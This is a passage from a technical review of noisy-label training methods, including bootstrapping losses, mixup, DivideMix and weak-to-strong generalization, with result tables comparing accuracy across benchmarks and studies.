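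The gains are largest on asymmetric noise with a hundred classes, where a fixed w helps very little. At 80% symmetric noise, the method alone gains much less than mixup adds elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues found that the two combine well. They trained versions with and without mixup, with one network or two that supply each other's targets, and with and without averaging the network's weights over training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

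| Version | 40% noise, no mixup | 40% noise, mixup | 80% noise, no mixup | 80% noise, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 90.8% | 91.1% | 72.5% | 81.4% |
| One network, averaged weights | 92.1% | 93.0% | 76.5% | 87.2% |
| Two networks | 91.9% | 93.5% | 73.5% | 84.8% |
| Two networks, averaged weights | 93.0% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 88.6% |

Mixup adds less than two points at 40% noise and between 8 and 11 at 80%. At 80%, it helps more than either of the other additions in every row. Together with the joint method's ablation, this is good evidence that mixup provides a benefit that prediction-based corrections do not, at least when the noise is random and heavy. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test with asymmetric noise.

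### DivideMix: treating suspect labels as missing

DivideMix, which Li and colleagues also published in 2020, goes further and discards suspect labels. It blends labels with predictions, as described earlier, only for images that the mixture model classifies as probably clean. For suspect images, it replaces the label with the averaged predictions of its two networks.

DivideMix then makes two randomly distorted copies of every image and blends each copy with a partner drawn from the two groups combined. It replaces λ with the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so the first image always has the larger share, which averages 64% at the α of 4 used on CIFAR. The loss is the cross-entropy if the first image comes from the clean group, and the squared difference between the prediction and the target if it comes from the suspect group. The squared difference can never exceed 2, which limits the harm from a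 confidently wrong guess. A weight controls how much the squared-difference loss counts, and the class-balance term R guards against collapse, as in the joint method.

Li and colleagues tuned only that weight separately for each experiment. It was 150 on CIFAR-100 at 50% noise and above, and 25 to 50 on CIFAR-10 at the same levels. It was zero on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise, on Clothing1M, and on WebVision, a collection of photographs from web searches. With a weight of zero, a suspect image affects training only through R and as the smaller part of a blend with a clean image. So on real label errors, DivideMix amounts to selecting images, softening their labels with predictions, and mixing.

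The blended labels are a form of soft bootstrapping, and removing them shows where they matter. The table gives the best accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Version of DivideMix | 80% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Without blending predictions into labels | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| One network that divides its own data | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Predictions from a single copy of each image | 92.2% | 89.5% |
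| Simplest version (one network, no blending) | 89.7% | 86.5% |

Blending adds 0.2 points under random noise and 5.7 under asymmetric noise. This fits the earlier calculation, because errors between similar classes have small losses, so many of them end up in the clean group, where only blending can correct them. Li and colleagues did not include a version without mixup, so mixup's contribution is unknown.

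The next table compares the three methods. "ELR+" is early-learning regularisation with two networks, averaged weights and mixup. The CIFAR figures are peak accuracies, and the joint method's figures come from whichever version did better at each noise level.

| Test | Standard training | Joint method | ELR+ | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
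| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 62.9% | 86.8% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0% | 87.4% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 19.9% | 48.2% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| Clothing1M | 69.2% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

Both successors beat the joint method in every setting, with the largest gains where it was weakest. They also need more computation because each trains two networks. When Liu and colleagues held out a tenth of the training set to choose the stopping point, ELR+ scored 91.1% instead of 93.3% at 80% noise.

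### Tests by other groups

Ciortan, Dupuis and Peel (2021), in *A Framework Using Contrastive Learning for Classification with Noisy Labels*, added the joint method, dynamic bootstrapping with mixup, as a final stage of training. They first trained a ResNet-18 without labels by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give two distorted copies of one picture similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones. They then trained it on the noisy labels with one of three losses: standard cross-entropy, early-learning regularisation or a noise-resistant combination of two losses.

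Their version differs from the original only in weighting both the images and their losses by how likely the labels are to be right. If a dog image with a suspect label makes up a tenth of the mixed picture, its label also makes up a tenth of the target. On CIFAR-100 the addition raised accuracy in most settings and helped most with cross-entropy and early-learning regularisation. They plotted these gains instead of tabulating them and did not run the test on Clothing1M or WebVision. They conclude that no such addition helps consistently across datasets and kinds of noise.

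The label-free pretraining made a much larger difference. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of early-learning regularisation from 18.3% to 84.8%. The 18.3% calls for caution, since Liu and colleagues had reported 73.9% for the method without pretraining. Ciortan and colleagues used a smaller network and the same settings for every kind of noise, whereas Liu and colleagues had tuned theirs. At 40% asymmetric noise, Ciortan and colleagues got 72.3%, compared with the 90.1% Liu and colleagues had reported.

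Reported results for DivideMix on CIFAR-100 also differ between studies. At 80% symmetric noise, Ciortan and colleagues cite a replication that reached 49.5% accuracy, while Li and colleagues reported 59.6%. At 40% asymmetric noise, the same replication reached 50.9%, while Liu and colleagues got 72.1% with the public code. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between competing methods.

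At low noise the results are more stable. Galatolo and colleagues replicated early-learning regularisation with 20% symmetric noise and found that it raised accuracy from 72.3% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.8% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100. With clean labels on CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 73.7%. They also tried it on 63,000 product pictures from a Swedish online shop, which estimates that 10% to 20% of its products are miscategorised. The improvement there was limited, and hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same errors.

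### Human labelling errors

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N replace the labels of the CIFAR training images with ones from crowd workers. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The "Random 1" set uses one of the three labels for each image, and 17% of its labels are wrong. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three people gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, 40% of the labels are wrong.

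In 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues tested standard training, mixup, and mixup on labels predicted by cross-validation on these datasets. They used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100N and a ResNet-18 for the others. Each cell gives the best accuracy, then the average over the last ten epochs (for Clothing1M, the final accuracy).

| Data | Standard training | Mixup | Mixup on predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
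| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 86.1% / 82.5% | 91.1% / 87.4% | 92.0% / 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 77.2% / 62.5% | 82.4% / 68.3% | 88.3% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 46.3% / 42.1% | 51.4% / 50.2% | 60.4% / 59.8% |
| Clothing1M | 62.1% / 58.6% | 67.5% / 64.2% | 68.6% / 67.2% |

Mixup gains about five points at the peak on all four sets, so its benefit carries over to human errors. It does not stop memorisation on the Worst set, where accuracy still falls by 14 points. Replacing the labels with predictions almost removes that fall, which suggests that correcting labels and mixing them have separate effects on human errors too. Human errors are also harder than random ones. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, standard training peaked at 83.0% in the same study, almost six points higher than on the Worst set.

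Mixup's measured gain depends on the baseline. *ε-Softmax* (2025), a study of losses that resist label noise, reports 77.7% for standard training on the Worst set, close to the figure above. But it reports 55.5% for standard training on CIFAR-100N, nine points more than Liu, Li and colleagues' baseline and four points more than their mixup result, so their five-point gain from mixup is weak evidence. On the Worst set, several methods in *ε-Softmax* that change only the loss reach a best accuracy between 80% and 81%, so mixup's 82.4% is a slight improvement on a simple alternative. Islam and colleagues also note that the design of a synthetic benchmark can strongly affect which method seems best.

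Most recent leading methods on human errors are complex systems that follow DivideMix. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, *XMix* reports accuracies of 77.3% for DivideMix, 80.2% for its own method and 81.6% for the best competitor, which cleans the labels with a model trained on captioned images. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with human errors, *XMix* reached 90.3% and the method it builds on reached 90.0%. These comparisons between whole systems do not show what mixing or bootstrapping contributes.

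### Pretrained networks

Most people now start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images, which should have less need to learn the basics from noisy labels. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in this setting by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 passes over the data and averaging five runs.

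| Data | Standard training | Early-learning regularisation | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 75.5% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 41.1% | 73.9% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 53.4% | 75.6% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100N | 56.8% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20% symmetric | 68.8% | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| WebVision, 50 classes | 77.8% | 80.1% | 81.7% |

Even with pretraining, standard training ended 40 points behind DivideMix with 60% symmetric noise and 16 points behind on human errors. The gap was under five points on WebVision and on Tiny-ImageNet with 20% noise. DivideMix fell nine points behind early-learning regularisation on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, and two points behind on Tiny-ImageNet with 40% input-dependent noise (73.4% against 75.6%). Asymmetric and input-dependent errors are harder to detect from the loss than random ones.

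Standard training comes closest to the specialised methods when the pretraining is good and the noise is mild. With a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, Ciortan and colleagues reached 75.7% accuracy on WebVision with standard training and 76.2% with early-learning regularisation. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the same pretraining with a single linear layer on top gave 91.7% and 92.9% respectively. With 40% asymmetric noise, that set-up gave 84.7% for standard training and only 68.4% for early-learning regularisation. A slightly larger classifier raised the latter to 89.5%.

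A stronger pretrained model also narrows the differences between methods. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, the methods that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested on a ResNet-50 range from 75.2% to 85.1%. On ViT-B/16, a larger transformer image model, they range from 91.0% to 92.7%. There is no result for standard training on ViT-B/16, so it is unclear how much any correction improves on it. DivideMix is also slow on the larger model, taking 1,596 seconds per pass against 458 for their method.

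Their own method is close to dynamic soft bootstrapping without mixup. It uses a two-group beta mixture to weight the given label and the network's prediction. A third term encourages similar predictions on a lightly and a strongly distorted copy of each image, mainly for images that the mixture does not clearly assign to either group. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, training with the weighted label term alone gave 57.7%. Adding the prediction term raised this to 70.4%, and adding the third term raised it to 78.2%. The prediction term added 12.7 points there but 4.4 points at 60% symmetric noise, so here too the prediction helps most when the errors fall between similar classes.

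The main change is that the mixture is fitted to a count of the passes in which the network's top class has disagreed with the given label, instead of to the loss after the latest pass. Unlike the loss, this count cannot fall when the network memorises the label. With 40% input-dependent noise, fitting the mixture to the loss gave 78.2% accuracy when the first phase of training lasted one pass and 68.8% when it lasted eight. Fitting it to the count gave 82.7% and 81.5% respectively. A pretrained network fits wrong labels within a few passes, as Arazo and colleagues had found on Clothing1M, so a measure that does not fall with memorisation removes one of the obstacles to bootstrapping there.

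## Hard bootstrapping when a weaker model supplies the labels

Hard bootstrapping improves the training targets only when the network's predictions are more accurate than the labels. A large language model learns a great deal before fine-tuning, so its predictions may be more accurate even when the labels contain systematic errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by fine-tuning large models on labels from much smaller ones.

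Burns and colleagues used a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Developers steer language models partly by training them on human judgements of their answers. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people cannot judge it reliably, and training on their judgements may teach the model to repeat their mistakes.

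### The weak-to-strong experiment

They first fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels. The supervisor then labels the other half, and a large pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels. To find out what the large model could have achieved, they also fine-tune a copy of it on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

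gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model predicts the best move, and reward modelling, in which it predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred.

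Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels already beat the supervisor in almost every setting. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. In chess, students recovered over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10%.

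### The auxiliary confidence loss

To discourage the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards confidence in the student's own answer. Let q be the supervisor's probabilities and z the student's prediction, hardened to a single class. In this report's notation, their auxiliary confidence loss is

L = (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with q) + w × (cross-entropy with z)

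Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the weighted sum of the cross-entropies with q and z equals a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − w)q + wz. As Burns and colleagues point out, this is a bootstrapping loss. It differs from the hard bootstrapping loss of Reed and colleagues only in that the given label is a set of probabilities instead of one class.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a weight α, which is the same as w in this report. α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The gradual start makes sense because the student's classification layer is new and its first predictions are poor.

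To keep a network from memorising a wrong one-hot label, the weight w on its own prediction must be above one half. The required w is lower when the supervisor is less than certain. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer a probability of s, that answer's share of the target is (1 − w)s, and the student can keep predicting the right answer if this share is below one half.

| Prediction weight w | Target for the wrong answer, s = 1 | Target for the wrong answer, s = 0.8 |
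|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A weight of 0.5 on the student's own prediction is just enough when the supervisor is less than fully confident, and 0.75 is enough even when it is fully confident. The weight of 0.2 that Reed and colleagues used would fail in both cases.

### Keeping the predicted classes balanced

Because the loss puts so much weight on the student's own predictions, the student could collapse to a single answer. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues harden the predictions with a threshold set separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the examples lie above it, rather than a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the student gives the four questions in a batch probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "yes", the first two become "yes" and the other two "no".

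This serves the same purpose as the class-balance term in Arazo and colleagues' joint method, and it also requires the true share of each class. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so each class made up half the data. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the shares from the supervisor's predictions.

The balancing also introduces errors. In a random batch of 32 examples from a balanced dataset, the number of "yes" examples differs from 16 by about two on average, so even a perfect student would get about two wrong hardened labels per batch. When the threshold is far from 0.5, the hardened class can also differ from the student's most likely class, and the one-half rule holds only roughly. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

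### Results by task and model gap

The loss worked best when the student was far larger than the supervisor. On the language tasks, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

With smaller students the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also had little effect or did some harm when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The condition for bootstrapping would explain part of this pattern. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of the examples and the student on 20%, a w of 0.75 lowers the share of target weight on wrong answers from 30% to 22.5%. If the student is instead wrong on 35%, the share rises to about 34%.

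Other methods did best on the remaining tasks. In chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. They call this bootstrapping too, but it is unrelated to the bootstrapping loss. In reward modelling, fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. The balancing step is also impractical when the answer is a chess move or free text instead of one of a few classes.

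### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues also used true labels to find each student's peak accuracy. On the language tasks with large gaps between the models, stopping training at the peak recovered about 15 points more of the gap than stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. With the confidence loss, the difference was about 5 points.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. This happened because the student was learning which kinds of question the supervisor gets wrong. It cannot have been memorising individual labels, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

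A more direct measure is how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer on test questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

As an invented example, suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then 0.63 + 0.12 = 75%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 81%. If the student copies only 30% of the wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 84% and its agreement falls to 72%. Burns and colleagues found agreement below accuracy in a handful of their most successful settings, which means that the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the supervisor's labels.

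### Errors that follow a pattern

Burns and colleagues ran a controlled test on SciQ, a set of science questions, to separate the effects of the number and type of errors. They trained linear classifiers on one model's internal representation. The supervisors saw only some of the features and the students saw more, so a student could reproduce every supervisor mistake exactly. The students were barely better than their supervisors.

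They then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, randomly flipped to give the same error rates. The students became much more accurate than these labels, because random errors largely cancel out. When they randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels, the students recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

A large pretrained student starts with knowledge that the supervisor lacks, and that knowledge can protect it from systematic errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a simple nonlinear model in which the student learns the easy features of the task from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for the hard ones. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proves, in another simplified model, that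 a student can succeed even when the weak labels are barely better than random guesses. Under other conditions in the same model, the student does no better than guessing.

The protection fails if the mistakes are very easy to copy. Burns and colleagues put a sentence with the supervisor's answer in every prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

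Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so future ones may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. This weakens the analogy with human supervision. The experiment may also be too easy because the students had probably seen similar questions and answers in pretraining.

Burns and colleagues also tried other regularisers, but dropout, stronger weight decay, a loss designed for noisy labels and a penalty for answering reworded questions differently brought no significant improvement. Nobody appears to have published a test of mixup in this setting.

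### Later tests with open models

Tests on smaller, openly available models have found much weaker effects. In the blog post *weak to strong*, EleutherAI's interpretability team used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. With w = 0.5, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135, one-sided test). The team estimates that Burns and colleagues' own results show little effect for models of about this size.

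A version with soft predictions, which is equivalent to an entropy penalty, did not convincingly beat cross-entropy either. Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's predictions, the approach that Das and colleagues analysed for random noise, also did not convincingly beat it. The team suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may already draw out most of what the student knows about these tasks.

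*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested the loss on images and text. In the rows marked "shift", the supervisor's training data differed from the data it had to label. For example, the photographs came from different wildlife cameras.

| Task | Student | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DINO ViT-B/8 | 66.8% | 68.3% |
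| Wildlife cameras (shift) | DINO ViT-B/8 | 46.8% | 48.0% |
| Satellite images (shift) | DINO ViT-B/8 | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Product reviews | Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Product reviews (shift) | Qwen2.5 14B | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Medical exams (shift) | Meditron-70B | 27.6% | 27.5% |

The loss helped on three of the four image datasets and was slightly worse in six of seven text comparisons. The medical result matters because the supervisor had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the gap in size was large. However, the supervisor's accuracy was 25.7%, and the student reached only 36.4% when trained on correct labels, so most of the supervisor's labels were wrong and the student knew little about the task.

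The best weight also seems to depend on the size of the student. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters on labels from models with 14 or 70 million, to see whether fairness and robustness carry over. Performance tended to worsen as they raised the maximum w from 0 to 1, and they settled on values between 0.1 and 0.3.

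How similarly the student and supervisor answer may matter more than their sizes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the confidence loss with more recent open models and reports that the student gains more on tasks where its answers are less similar to the supervisor's.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, changed the part of the loss that compares the student with the supervisor. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the student's prediction p and the supervisor's probabilities q:

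L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

With two classes, the pull towards the supervisor's preferred answer is p(1 − p) log(q/(1 − q)), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for that answer. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the student is confident, whichever answer it prefers. Suppose the student gives the right answer 0.9 and the supervisor gives the wrong one 0.8:

| Loss | Pull towards the wrong answer |
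|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 |
| Hard bootstrapping, w = 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Hard bootstrapping, w = 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.12 |

Reverse cross-entropy thus weakens the pull almost as much as a large w, without using the student's prediction as a target. But its pull never changes direction, so a student trained until it fitted this example completely would be certain of the wrong answer, whereas bootstrapping with w = 0.75 would stop at a probability of 0.2.

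Yao and colleagues used GPT-2 models to choose the more harmless of two answers. They set w to 0.2 because their batches were small and the balancing threshold made training unstable. The confidence loss gave a slight gain over cross-entropy, and the version with reverse cross-entropy did consistently better. Without the confidence term, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings with GPT-2 models. Reverse losses had a smaller advantage with the more capable Pythia models.

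They also prove a guarantee for the closely related reverse KL divergence, which subtracts the student's entropy from the reverse cross-entropy. Write KL(a, b) for the average of Σₖ aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ), which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Then

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

The student is better than the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof assumes unlimited data and a student whose possible predictions form a convex set that includes the true ones. A pretrained model with only its last layer trained comes closest to this setting.

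### Estimating trust in each label

A fixed w treats every weak label alike, as static bootstrapping does. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents at Anthropic search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. On a dataset of human preferences between chat answers, people tuned existing methods for a week, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents' best method recovered 97%. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so part of this figure may reflect tuning to the test data.

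One of their methods, which recovered 78%, closely resembles dynamic bootstrapping. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, based on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the large model's own preference, and whether the two agree. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the large model's preference, trains the student on the result, and repeats the estimate with the student's improved predictions.

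For example, suppose the large model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor chooses B 30% of the time when A is right and 70% of the time when B is right, the new target for A is 0.79, so A is still the preferred answer. If the supervisor is more reliable and the figures are 5% and 95%, the target for A is 0.32, so B becomes the preferred answer. Dynamic bootstrapping weights the label using only the loss, so it would give the label a low weight in both cases.

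When Wen and colleagues used this method in Anthropic's production training, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the model's own preferences being too weak to correct the labels when they asked it to choose between two answers in one word. They did not try letting the model reason before choosing.
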